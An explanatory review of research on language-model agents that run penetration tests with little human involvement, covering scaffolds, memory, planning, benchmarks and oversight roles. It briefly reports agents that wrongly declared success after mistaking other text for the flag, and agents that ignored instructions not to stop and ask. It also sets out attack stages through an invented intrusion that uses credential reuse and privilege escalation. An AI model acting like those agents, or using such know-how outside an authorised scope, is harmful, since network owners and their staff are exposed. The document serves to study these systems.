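# How far language-model agents can run network security tests without a human

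## How a language-model agent works through a security test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses and report them to the owner. Organisations also run scanners, programs that compare a network with lists of known flaws, but these show only that a weakness may exist. A tester tries to exploit it, and often combines several minor weaknesses into a serious one. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual practice and warns that it takes a lot of labour and expertise, because testers run real attacks on real systems and can damage them. Because of the cost and risk, NIST thought one test a year might be enough.

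Since 2023, researchers and companies have tried to hand network security testing to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Agents can now work on a network for hours. Saying that they work "without a human" can mean that an agent reaches a particular goal, such as the contents of a protected database. It can also mean that the agent delivers a test the network's owner can rely on, which is a much stronger claim.

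### The stages of a test

NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the owner and the testers agree in writing on the scope, meaning the systems and actions the owner permits, and on what to do if something breaks.

Practitioners usually divide the rest of the test into smaller stages. Reconnaissance means finding out which machines on the network respond, what software they run, and who uses them. The tester then looks for weaknesses by checking these findings for known flaws and anything that looks out of place. Gaining access means using one of those weaknesses to get a foothold, often with no more rights than an ordinary employee has. Raising privileges means turning those limited rights into an administrator's. Lateral movement means using one machine or account to reach another. Finally, the tester writes the report and removes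 the tools and files that the test left behind.

The tester returns to discovery after each successful attack, because the new position exposes machines and files that the tester could not see before. NIST's diagram of the process shows this with an arrow from attack back to discovery. Ordinary scripts handle penetration testing badly in large part because each step depends on what the last one found.

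NIST lists misconfigurations first among the weaknesses that testers exploit. A misconfiguration is a mistake in how somebody set up a system rather than a fault in its code, such as a default password that nobody changed or a folder that every employee can open when only two should. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) counts stolen passwords and chains of misconfigurations among the usual routes of real breaches. A flaw in widely used software has an entry in a public catalogue and usually a patch. No catalogue lists the folder, so the tester has to notice that its access settings are wrong for this particular organisation.

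### The loop

The scaffold is ordinary software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. It sends the model a text containing the goal, the scope, a description of the available tools and the notes so far. The model chooses a tool and writes instructions for it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model then chooses its next step using the updated notes, which may now record another machine or another failed attempt. The loop repeats until the model marks the work as finished, the run exhausts its token budget (the cap on the text the model may read and write), or a person stops it.

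The model retains nothing about the network between turns, so it can work only from the text that the scaffold sends. The most important part of that text is the campaign state, a record of hosts, accounts, credentials and routes, and of the actions already tried. An error in this record, such as a misread scan, does lasting harm because the model treats it as fact when making later choices.

In the earliest systems, a person carried out the steps that models now carry out through tools. For *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had certified penetration testers enter whatever the models proposed, including obvious mistakes, and report the output back. They then built PentestGPT, which advised a human operator through three parts: one kept the overall plan, another wrote instructions for the next task, and a third condensed the output that the operator pasted in. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven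 Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe later development as a series of bottlenecks. In 2023 and 2024, developers connected models directly to scanners and command lines, which removed the human relay, but long runs then accumulated more text than the models could handle well. In 2024 and 2025, developers divided the work among teams of agents. Since 2025, some have trained models by trial and error, with a reward for each success that software can verify. The stages are less distinct in practice, and the survey's own table lists PentestGPT among the tool-using systems although its text treats it as the main example of text-only advice. Still, the trend toward less human involvement is clear. Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, from April 2026, describes an open-source system of that name that takes a goal and then plans, researches and runs the test with little human direction.

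### Why a long test overflows the context window

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Security tests fill it quickly, because one scan can return pages of mostly irrelevant output and every failed attempt adds more text. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested OpenAI models with windows of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The most common cause of failure, with 74 occurrences, was lost context, meaning that the model no longer had the earlier results it needed.

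Context windows have since grown to a million tokens in some models, but the tests have grown too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) draws on runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens in a cyber range, a simulated network built for evaluation, where reaching a protected database takes 32 steps. Some of that budget presumably goes to rereading the same text, since the scaffold resends the record at each turn, but no current window could hold a run of that size.

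Even before the window is full, models recall information less accurately as the text in it grows, according to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Engineers call this effect context rot, and Anthropic says every model shows it, some more mildly than others. Deng and colleagues saw a related problem in 2023. The models they tested focused on the most recent task, kept testing one service until they had nothing left to try, and left earlier discoveries unused.

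Scaffolds can keep an agent's context window from filling up in several ways, and Anthropic's developer documentation defines three of them. Compaction replaces the contents of the window with a summary. Clearing drops old tool results that the agent could fetch again and keeps only a record that the call took place. Memory means notes that the agent writes to a file outside the window as it works and can consult later. A scaffold can also start sub-agents. Each begins with an almost empty window and a narrow task, such as examining one machine, and returns a short result to the supervising agent. ARTEMIS, the scaffold that Lin and colleagues built, combines most of these methods. It keeps a task list and notes, delegates to sub-agents, and splits a long run into sessions, summarising progress and clearing the window between them.

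Each of these remedies loses information. An agent that writes a summary in the second hour has to guess what will matter in the sixth. A sub-agent sent to look at a web server may see a password for something else and leave it out of its result because it was irrelevant to the task. Notes help only if the agent writes down the right thing and later reads it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from memory. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, argue that better models largely remove the limits of small context windows. In their view, poor judgement about effort persists because agents have no estimate of how hard a path will be, so they commit early to an unpromising one or keep exploring and never act. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, rank memory management among the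 main differences between good and bad systems. The two positions overlap, though, because Deng and colleagues also count forgotten credentials among the lasting failures. A model whose window is large enough to hold a password may still not use it at the right moment.

### An invented example

Suppose a small firm has an office workstation, a file server and a payroll server. The owner wants to know whether an employee could read the salaries, so the owner gives an agent an ordinary employee's account. The agent may test all three machines but must not alter any payroll record.

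The agent starts with a scan, which returns the three machines and the services each one offers. It then lists the folders that the employee's account can open on the file server. One is for general use, and the other belongs to the IT department and should not be open to other employees. The agent records this access as a finding. It is a misconfiguration, because the server's software works as intended. The IT folder contains an old set-up document with the name and password of a maintenance account.

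The agent tries that account on the payroll server, and the server refuses it. An agent with the habit that Deng and colleagues described in 2023 would now keep hammering at the same door, and might lock the account and inconvenience the staff who depend on it. What allows a better choice is the state of the notes:

| Item | Known so far | Already tried | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | Accepts remote logins | Nothing | Maintenance account |
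| File server | All staff can open the IT folder | Read the set-up document | Other files in the folder |
| Payroll server | Admits only certain accounts | Maintenance account, refused | Other routes |

The agent sets the payroll server aside for now and tries the maintenance account on the workstation. The login works and gives the agent administrator rights, so one step achieves both lateral movement and privilege escalation. The workstation belongs to a finance clerk who has saved a copy of last month's salaries on it, so the answer to the owner's question is yes. The agent writes up the route, removes the files it placed on the workstation and stops.

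The revision depended on keeping the name of the server that had refused the account. If a summary between the two logins had shortened "the payroll server refuses the maintenance account" to "the maintenance account does not work", the agent would have had no reason to try the account anywhere else.

### Where people remain in an "autonomous" test

A person can oversee such a run in three ways. In step approval, which is what "human in the loop" strictly means, the person approves each action before it takes effect. In live monitoring, the person watches and can stop the run but does not approve each action. In a review of findings, the person checks the reported results after the run ends.

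These arrangements protect against different faults. Only step approval can prevent a harmful action, but it gives up most of the speed that makes agents attractive. A monitor can stop an action already under way, if the monitor understands in time what is happening. A reviewer can reject false findings, but comes too late to prevent damage and is unlikely to notice a weakness that the agent never looked for.

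Studies that call their agents autonomous usually mean that nobody approves the steps. Lin and colleagues set out to measure fully autonomous systems on a university's live network, where human supervision was warranted. A member of the research team watched every run and could end it, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The researchers and IT staff also triaged the reported weaknesses. If a monitor never steps in, the result can fairly be credited to the agent, but a handful of runs without an intervention is weak evidence about how often one would be needed.

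The human relay in the 2023 PentestGPT experiments fits none of the three roles, since the testers were told not to exercise judgement. Their skill still affected the results, because they corrected instructions that suited an older version of a tool and used their own expertise to operate programs with graphical windows. The label "autonomous" is therefore of little use unless one also knows who could stop the agent, who repaired its mistakes and who checked its claims.

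### What a reliable test has to deliver

An owner who pays for a penetration test can reasonably expect valid findings, reasonable coverage, repeatability, conduct that stays within scope and does no damage, and a usable report. NIST's guide gives grounds for each of these, although it does not present them as a list.

A valid finding is a reported weakness that a check confirms is real. Automated tools report many weaknesses that aren't real, and NIST cautions that checking one tool's results with another can reproduce the same false alarms. Checking by hand is slower but more accurate. The useful measure is the valid-finding rate, which is the share of reported weaknesses that such a check confirms.

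Coverage is harder to judge, because no tester finds everything and nobody knows how many weaknesses a live network contains. Even among the ten professionals whom Lin and colleagues recruited, most weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. "Reasonable" coverage can therefore only mean that the tester checked the machines in scope for the main kinds of weakness and stated what the test left out.

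A test is repeatable if a second run on an unchanged network produces much the same findings, and if another tester can reproduce each finding from the record. NIST recommends logging every action with its time, the tool and the target. Language models make tests harder to repeat, because the same model with the same instructions may take a different route each time. In their 2026 experiments, Deng and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero but still reported the best of three attempts, because they considered penetration testing inherently unpredictable. That is a fair way to find out what an agent can do, but an owner who commissions one test gets only one attempt, which may be less successful.

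Staying in scope involves more than keeping to a list of addresses, because the plan may also exclude particular systems (a payroll database, in NIST's example) and forbid particular actions, such as changing files, on systems that are otherwise open to testing. Testing can also do damage within the scope. Lin and colleagues point out that a large scan, the most routine step, can slow critical services much as a deliberate attack would. If testers are unsure during a test whether something is permitted, NIST expects them to discuss it with a named contact at the organisation, and to alert that contact at once if they find a critical weakness. An agent that runs unattended overnight can do neither unless its scaffold can pause the work and reach a person.

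The report describes each weakness, rates its risk and explains how to fix it. NIST also wants the report to identify root causes, since one insecure default setting may have left a dozen folders open. The owner can use the log to tell the tester's actions from those of a real intruder who was in the network at the same time.

By these expectations, the agent in the invented example achieved its goal of reading the salaries but completed only a small part of a test. Its only check of the payroll server was one refused login, so the owner cannot conclude that the server is secure or that closing the IT folder will keep the salaries safe. Another run might have started with the workstation and missed the folder entirely.

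There is still a good argument for measuring whether an agent reaches its goal. An attacker needs only one path, and a goal that an agent demonstrably reached is firmer evidence than a long list of suspected flaws. Reaching the goal may well be the better measure of how dangerous agents are in the wrong hands. It also proves that there is a way into the network, but an agent's failure to find one is almost no evidence that the network is secure.

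Capture-the-flag tasks, a common test format, are self-contained puzzles that an agent solves by recovering a hidden string. Their designers make sure that a solution exists, usually along a single path. Deng and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that a real system may have no exploitable weakness, or may require a broad search over many machines. The correct result for a well-maintained network is a careful account of everything the tester tried without success, but capture-the-flag scoring doesn't count that. Most benchmarks also score only pass or fail, as He and colleagues point out, so an agent that completes every step except the last gets the same zero as one that never started. Peng and colleagues found that some agents mistook other text for the hidden string and stopped as if they had finished. Checking the submitted string reveals this error in a puzzle, but a real network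 has no such string, so the owner could not tell from the results that the test had ended early.

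## Experiments on memory, planning and network maps

To find out which parts of a scaffold matter, researchers remove one part (an ablation) or add one, then run the same tests again. This is hard to do with agents because results vary between runs, long runs are expensive, and some parts cannot be removed without breaking the rest. Many published comparisons therefore change several things at once. Most also count goals reached, such as a recovered string or a shell (a command line on the target machine), rather than assess the quality of the whole security test.

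### How one bad entry misleads a plan

Suppose the agent in the invented firm had listed the maintenance password in its notes as belonging to the file server, because it found the document there. When it later looked for a way into the workstation, it would find no account to try in its notes. It would go back to scanning for flaws or start guessing passwords, and might report that the workstation had withstood the test.

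An outdated entry causes a different problem by leading the agent to misdiagnose failures. Suppose the IT department changes the maintenance password at noon, after the agent has logged in once. A plan that relies on the account will fail at the next login, and an agent that doesn't check whether its notes are current will look for the fault in its command or its tool. Routes can also become outdated. If the agent can reach the payroll server only through the workstation, and the finance clerk switches the workstation off, the agent loses access to every service behind it. A summary that reads "payroll server offline" would then be false, because the server is still running and only the route to it is broken.

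The agent can avoid most of this if the record has separate entries for the password, the place where it was found, each machine where the agent tried it, the result and the time. The agent can then see that the workstation accepted the account at 10:40, so a refusal at two o'clock suggests that the password has changed. PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues present in their 2026 paper, keeps a record of this kind. It holds hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities, each with a time and a link to the step that produced it. When the agent finds a new credential, the software also reconsiders any abandoned branches of the plan that the credential might unlock, so the model doesn't have to remember them.

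Real agents make such mistakes. Deng and colleagues read 200 failed runs from five systems and attributed 18% of the failures to forgetting, which includes losing credentials found during reconnaissance before they were needed. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in the logs of VulnBot, a system of several agents that share plain-text notes. On long tasks, VulnBot lost track of which machine it was working on and searched its own attacking machine for the string hidden on the target. Another time, the string appeared in the middle of a long output, but the model's summary recorded only that it had collected some system settings.

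*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of PentestGPT that accepts an observation only if it is an exact copy of part of a tool's real output. This stops the model from inventing evidence, but not from misunderstanding it. In one of the paper's runs with an older version, the model recovered a web address, mistook it for a memory address, and spent the rest of the run following it in the wrong tool.

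### Moving the map and the plan out of the model

Several designs go beyond better notes and take some of the work away from the model. Incalmo, which Singer and colleagues described in 2025, puts a layer of software between the model and the low-level tools. The model specifies a task, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine, and the layer works out the commands. It also keeps a map of the machines and the possible routes between them, so the model can choose a route without reconstructing the network from old scan results. Incalmo reached its target assets in 37 of 40 test environments, while the strongest baseline did so in 3.

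That is an enormous gap, but the comparison is between complete systems. Incalmo's layer supplies both reliable commands and a reliable map, so the headline figure can't be used to tell how much each contributes. Such a layer also limits the agent to tasks its designers foresaw, and Incalmo failed on the live university network where Lin and colleagues tried it.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) hands the reasoning itself to a classical planner. In classical planning, an older branch of AI, a person describes each possible action by its preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and its effects (what becomes true afterwards). For example, logging in to the workstation requires a reachable login service and an account. Its effect is access to the workstation, which is a precondition for reading the files there.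 A search program can chain such actions from the present facts to the goal, and it will find a chain of any length if the described actions allow one.

The usual form of this method doesn't suit security testing, because it requires a complete description of the situation and the result of every action in advance. Nobody knows what a scan will return until it has run. CheckMate, a system by Wang, Shi and colleagues, marks such effects as unknown. On each turn, the planner checks whether the goal is reachable from the known facts. If it isn't, the planner lists every action whose preconditions hold, a language model picks one, and an agent carries it out. A model, or a simple parser if the output has a fixed format, then translates the result into new facts for the planner. The process stops when the agent reaches the goal or no action remains.

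The researchers chose 120 target systems at random from Vulhub, a public collection of small, self-contained systems that each run a vulnerable application, and disguised their names. They compared CheckMate with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running the 2025 model Sonnet 4.5. CheckMate obtained an interactive shell in 88% of its attempts, and the researchers reported an improvement of over 20% in success rate. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average, less than half Claude Code's cost and time.

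Over three runs of each task, CheckMate succeeded every time, whereas Claude Code succeeded in all three runs on only 75% of tasks. Claude Code's costs also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 45% of the average, against 13% for CheckMate. For an owner who will pay for one test, CheckMate's consistency is arguably a more useful result than its higher success rate.

One target, an old version of a messaging server, shows where the extra cost came from. CheckMate needed three steps: a full scan, a check of the web interface to find the exact version, and the attack for that version. Claude Code took 26 steps. Its first scan failed because the command lacked administrator rights on its own machine. It could have rerun the command with those rights, but it wrote its own scanning programs instead. It tried the first 100 ports (the numbered channels on which services listen), then 1,000,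 then a list of common ones, and found the server only after widening the range again. Later it abandoned a half-configured attack to look at a different script.

CheckMate's advantage could come from its planner, its library of ready-made actions, or both. Wang, Shi and colleagues partly separated the two by testing other versions of Claude Code on 20 tasks, with three runs each. One version had a searchable library of more than 14,000 specialised tools and templates. Another kept its plan in a structured file and updated the file after every command. Both changes made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate remained cheaper, faster and more consistent. Reasoning over the plan with a separate program therefore seems to have helped more than just keeping the plan in order. The experiment would be stronger if it included a version with the planner but no action library.

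The planner's guarantee also covers only the actions in its library and the facts it receives. If the model misreads a version number, the planner's logic will be correct but based on a false fact. When the planner runs out of actions, this shows that nothing in the library works, which is a better negative result than an agent giving up. Because each Vulhub system contains a single application, the experiment hardly tested whether CheckMate can keep track of many machines.

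Wang, Zhang and colleagues built Intentest, which leaves the reasoning to the model but restricts where that reasoning can start. It stores the state of the campaign as a graph with two kinds of node: facts, which the agent has verified, and intents, which are actions it proposes to take. An intent can enter the graph only if it starts from at least one fact, and a successful intent produces new facts. In the invented firm, "the IT folder contains a maintenance password" and "the workstation accepts remote logins" would together support the intent to try logging in to the workstation with that password.

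Several agents can share this graph. If an agent claims an intent and then stops responding, the software releases the intent for another to claim. When an exploration task runs past its 180-second limit, the software tells the model to stop probing and gives it 90 seconds to report any facts in the partial output. This addresses a common problem in which a tool times out and the agent loses everything it had learned up to that point.

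Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Intentest on web capture-the-flag tasks from real competitions, with a limit of 40 rounds per task and the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in every system. Intentest solved 88.2% of the tasks and VulnBot 44.1%, which is consistent with 30 and 15 out of 34. The researchers conclude that the graph determines which tasks an agent can solve. They did not test this by removing the graph, because the rest of the system depends on it. They acknowledge that VulnBot also differs from Intentest in its tools and how it organises its agents. Their claim about the graph is therefore plausible but untested.

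Intentest has a separate module that compares the current situation with a library of past attacks and recommends a next step. With this module removed, Intentest solved exactly the same tasks within 40 rounds, but it needed an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7, and 18.3 instead of 9.4 on hard tasks.

Facts in Intentest's graph never change once the agent has verified them. This suits a puzzle, whose server does not change. On a company's network, people change passwords and switch machines off, so a permanent fact about a working login would become the kind of outdated entry described above. A graph for such a network would need a way to retire outdated facts.

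### Adding one function at a time

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) added five functions to AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal, three systems that divide work among modules. A global memory kept the results of earlier tasks available in later stages. Messaging passed one module's findings to the next in a structured form. A check before each tool call blocked redundant actions. Adaptive planning reordered the remaining work after a partial failure, and monitoring detected changes in the network while the agent worked. The targets were mostly practice machines from Hack The Box, a training platform, and Metasploitable, a deliberately vulnerable system. The table gives the share of subtasks each system completed before the additions and the percentage points the researchers credit to each function.

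| System | Start | Memory | Messaging | Tool check | Planning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +27.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +11.0 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

These figures are reasonable evidence that each function helped, but I would put no weight on their sizes or their order, in which planning ranks first in two of the three systems and memory in none. Each of the three rows adds up to exactly 100%, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the five functions had been tested separately, because their effects should overlap. For example, an agent that remembers a finding has less need of a message about it. The figures look more like each system's shortfall divided among five causes than like five independent measurements.

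The monitoring result is easier to interpret. Before the additions, every system the researchers tested failed every task that involved intercepting live traffic between two machines, because the agents worked from text snapshots of the network and couldn't react to brief events. Huang and colleagues report that monitoring solved this. Memory and planning alone could not have, since the agents would still have missed the events.

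Lovelace and colleagues ran a cleaner test of memory, because they could switch the added memory layer on and off within the same software. In the newer PentestGPT, one model acts as supervisor and chooses one task at a time. A second model carries it out, and ordinary code checks the evidence and stores it in a database. The supervisor receives only the open tasks, the last four closed ones, six recent observations and whatever the current work depends on, so older findings stay in the database but drop out of its view. The memory layer copied every observation into notes that the supervisor could consult before ordering more exploration.

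Lovelace and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and three public practice machines, Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll, with two or three runs per machine in each condition. Every run succeeded, with or without the notes. On Bob the supervisor needed an average of 9.0 decisions with the notes and 9.3 without, and the average costs were a cent apart. On Tr0ll it needed 6.3 decisions with the notes and 9.0 without. They do not credit the notes for this difference, because the supervisor had never repeated any exploration on Tr0ll, so there was no repetition for the notes to prevent. Individual runs on Bob without the notes cost between $1.84 and $10.28, and with that much variation three runs cannot establish a difference of this size.

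The older PentestGPT was tested with a different kind of memory, a small wiki that the model updated on every cycle. In five runs per condition on Metasploitable 2 with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, the wiki left the number of cycles unchanged at 2.4. It raised reasoning time from 99 to 287 seconds per cycle because the model had to write the entries itself. In an early version of the newer system, both the supervisor and the model that carried out the tasks could consult the notes. On one task with a tight turn limit, the model carrying out the task used up its turns on lookups and stopped one step short of full control of the machine. Lovelace and colleagues then restricted the notes to the supervisor.

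### Whether memory or planning is the bottleneck

Lovelace and colleagues think that planning, more than memory, now limits these agents. They base this partly on a comparison of the two generations of PentestGPT. The older one, with Kimi K2.5 and a person who typed in its commands without judging them, solved Metasploitable 2 in all five runs but did not solve the other two machines, Bob and Tr0ll. It completed 7 of 14 steps in its only run on Bob, and 9 and 7 of 14 in two runs on Tr0ll. The newer one, with Claude Opus 4.8 and nobody typing commands, solved each machine in all three of its runs without the notes.

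The comparison shows progress but not its cause, as the researchers say. The model, scaffold, degree of autonomy and memory all changed together. All three machines also have public walkthroughs, which may have been in the models' training data, so a model that appeared to work out a solution might have recalled it.

The transcripts of the older system's three failures are better evidence. In each, the agent already had information it needed and didn't act on it. On Bob, it spent about six cycles on variations of one way of gaining administrator rights. In the first Tr0ll run, it found a file whose name was the password, tried the file's misleading contents, and then guessed passwords for about ten cycles. A better memory would not have helped in either case.

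The second Tr0ll run fits the argument less well. For roughly the first two-thirds of it, the agent re-examined a login service and a recording of network traffic as though it had never seen them. Lovelace and colleagues count at least three losses of context in that stretch. They classify the final failure as a misreading because the run ended with the agent following the web address it had misunderstood. That describes the ending fairly, but the agent repeated forgotten work for most of the run, which hardly suggests that memory has stopped mattering.

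The newer system did not strain its memory on those three machines either, so the researchers also tried a longer target, Hack The Box's Enigma. They gave Claude Opus 5 up to 60 decisions in each of three runs, with the added notes switched off, and it never gained a foothold. Each run contained 24 to 26 tasks that mapped the target in more detail and 27 to 32 that tested something. The final records show no exploitation attempts in two runs and four in the third. The supervisor never ordered the same task twice, but it returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run with slightly different objectives. Lovelace and colleagues conclude that it kept dividing the problem into smaller parts and had not forgotten its earlier work.

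I think this goes further than the evidence allows. During a run of nearly 60 tasks, the supervisor could see only a handful of recent observations and those its current work depended on. A planner that can no longer see an early clue may fail to connect it with a later one rather than search for it again, and a count of repeated tasks would miss that. Lovelace and colleagues suggest the obvious next experiment, running Enigma again with the notes switched on. Until someone does, the Enigma runs are compatible with either explanation.

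Deng and colleagues reached a similar view from a larger sample. Of their 200 failed runs, they attributed 42% to missing tools, wrong commands or gaps in knowledge, which better engineering can fix. Supplying PentestGPT with missing tool instructions, for example, raised its score on a set of 104 web tasks from 27% to 38%. They attributed the other 58% to problems with planning and tracking state: forgetting (18%), committing too early to one path (16%), a poor balance between exploring and acting (12%), and failing to join successful steps into a chain (12%). The mix depended on task length. Tooling problems caused 68% of the failures on web tasks that usually needed one to three steps, while planning and state problems caused 79% on a practice network of five Windows machines, where attacks took five to ten steps.

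Their remedy is a score for how hard each path looks, which the agent recalculates as it works:

Difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the model's estimate of the steps remaining on a path, scaled against the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for speculation to 1.0 for a valid credential or a verified exploit. C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate on the path so far, adjusted so that a new path starts at 0.5. If a path scores above 0.6, the agent gathers more information, and if it scores below 0.3, the agent attacks. In between, the model decides which to do. The agent abandons a path that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

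Suppose the payroll server has refused two logins and the agent has no better idea than guessing. If this is the longest open path and the context window is 40% full, H is 1, E is 0.3, C is 0.4 and S is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.74, so the agent should look around more. Reading the finance clerk's files after one successful login is the shortest path and relies on a valid credential, so it scores about 0.15 and the agent should go ahead. The formula uses only the relative length of the paths, so the model doesn't need to count steps accurately. In a pilot study, its estimates were off by about four steps on average, but it ranked the paths fairly well.

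With this score, the rate of planning and state failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of tooling failures stayed the same. This is the strongest support for the planning side, but an agent using the score is also partly managing what it can remember, because one component, C, measures memory. C was included because of context rot, in which accuracy drops as the context window fills. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

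In CheckMate, the version of Claude Code with a structured planning file also had a lasting record, but it still did worse than the planner. This result and the transcripts from Bob and the first Tr0ll run suggest that planning is a larger problem than memory on short tasks with one target. There is almost no evidence yet on whether this holds on a network of dozens of machines, where an agent may need a password hours after finding it. Better planning also requires accurate information. Classical planning would be useless with a false list of facts, and the difficulty score would misdirect an agent whose notes listed an expired password as valid.

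### Purpose-built scaffolds against general-purpose agents

Purpose-built scaffolds take months to develop, but those from 2023 to 2025 often had little or no advantage over an ordinary coding agent with a suitable prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 outperformed four systems built for security testing (PentestGPT, PentestAgent, CAI and AutoPentester) on the Vulhub targets. Most of the older systems got little further than finding a possible method of attack.

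Better models have also narrowed the differences among the purpose-built systems. When Deng and colleagues ran five of them on the 104 web tasks, scores ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. They say the scaffolds were designed to make up for the models' weaknesses, so the scaffolds helped less as the models improved. Summaries compensated for small context windows, and separate agents for separate stages compensated for models' difficulty following long instructions.

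The scaffold still matters, and Claude Code has a well-developed one. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in another general-purpose agent, OpenInterpreter, instead of Claude Code, and then tested Claude Code with OpenAI's smaller o4-mini instead of Sonnet 4.5. Neither combination could identify an exploitable weakness on any target. Two rival coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (also with o4-mini) and Google's Gemini Code Assist, rarely got past scanning and often stopped to ask a person for a decision, despite instructions not to. Claude Code detected when a command had stalled, stopped it and tried something else.

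The 2026 results on web capture-the-flag tasks come from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who gave every system the same model:

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 100% | 90.9% | 75.0% | 88.2% |
| VulnBot | 72.7% | 36.4% | 25.0% | 44.1% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% | 45.5% | 0% | 41.2% |
| Pentest-R1 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| PentestGPT | 63.6% | 27.3% | 0% | 29.4% |
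| PentestAgent | 18.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 8.8% |

Claude Code did about as well overall as VulnBot, the best of the older purpose-built systems, and better than it on easy and medium tasks. Intentest's lead over Claude Code on easy tasks was small enough to be due to chance. The systems differed more clearly on the hard tasks, where Claude Code scored zero, but that score may understate its ability. It gave up on those tasks after an average of about 20 of its 40 rounds, and its prompt had told it that some challenges have no answer and that it could report failure. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much that permission contributed to its early stopping. Claude Code also ran on DeepSeek's model here, whereas in the Vulhub experiment it ran on a model from its own developer.

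Newer purpose-built systems beat both groups. Intentest doubled VulnBot's score, CheckMate outperformed Claude Code, and PentestGPT v2 reached 91% on the 104 web tasks, compared with 61% for the best older system. All three keep the plan or the campaign state in software outside the model. But in each case the people who built the system also ran the comparison and set up its rivals, and rankings can change sharply from one set of targets to another. For example, PentestAgent, which searches online for published attacks, beat CAI, Codex and Gemini Code Assist on Vulhub's known flaws but came last on the competition tasks.

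## Benchmarks of single stages against whole tests

An agent can fail at any stage of an attack, and a pass-or-fail score does not show which. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored nine language models on each stage separately, then ran whole attacks on the same targets. The best automated set-ups succeeded in 31% of the whole attacks, a figure reviewers were still citing in December 2026.

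### What PentestEval scored

PentestEval has 12 web application targets, which two certified penetration testers modelled on break-ins from the previous ten years. Three other experts independently attacked every target. All five then checked the solutions and merged them into an answer key, voting where they disagreed. The attacks take two to five steps, and one depends on a previously unpublished flaw.

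| Stage | Task | Score | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Scan the target with standard tools | Not scored | None |
| Weakness gathering | List weaknesses the target might have | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Weakness filtering | Discard those that cannot apply | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 |
| Attack decision-making | Rank what to attack next | Rank correlation with the experts | 0.25 |
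| Exploit generation | Write a script or command for one weakness | Share that work | 0.26 |
| Exploit revision | Repair one that does not run | Share repaired | 0.60 |

At every stage the model received the experts' answer to the previous stage, so the scores measure how well it works from correct information. Overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the total number of items on the two lists, counting shared items once. If the experts list four weaknesses and the model lists six, with two in common, the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25, even though the model found half of the experts' weaknesses. A rank correlation of 1 means the model's order matches the experts', 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the model's order is the reverse of the experts'.

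Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe a correlation of 0.25 as a success rate of 25%. They also average all five scores into an overall "success rate" of 0.41, which has no clear meaning because it mixes three kinds of measure.

In weakness gathering, the models found 45% of the experts' items on average but added many irrelevant ones. They scored only 0.17 on weaknesses with no entry in the public catalogue, such as weak passwords and misconfigurations. On one target, most models searched for flaws in a widely used programming framework and overlooked published flaws in the reporting application that ran on it.

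About half of the filtering errors involved version ranges written in symbols. Some models decided that version 5.0.20 fell outside "5.0.0 ≤ version ≤ 5.0.23", but answered correctly when the same range was written in words. When ranking weaknesses, the models judged each one by its own effect and ignored the steps that had to come first. On one target, GPT-4o did not see that it needed to get in as an administrator before it could use a more serious weakness.

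In exploit generation, 69% of the scripts and commands ran, but only 26% did what they were meant to do. Nearly half of the failures were missing required settings. One attack needed twelve settings, and GPT-4o supplied four. The model rankings for this stage are doubtful, though. Qwen-Max ranked first because of its command lines, but only 1% of them are listed as running and 95% as working. Both figures can be right only if the 95% refers to the few commands that ran, which would mean that the top-ranked model rarely wrote a valid command.

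### From stages to whole attacks

To test whole attacks, Yang and colleagues gave every system GPT-4o and a correct description of the target, so no system had to do its own reconnaissance. Each system made 36 attempts, three on each target. The simplest system was a fixed pipeline that ran the scored stages in order and passed each result to the next. The researchers then replaced the output of some stages with the experts' answers.

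| System | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| PentestGPT, operated by human experts | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 31% |
| Fixed pipeline | 31% |
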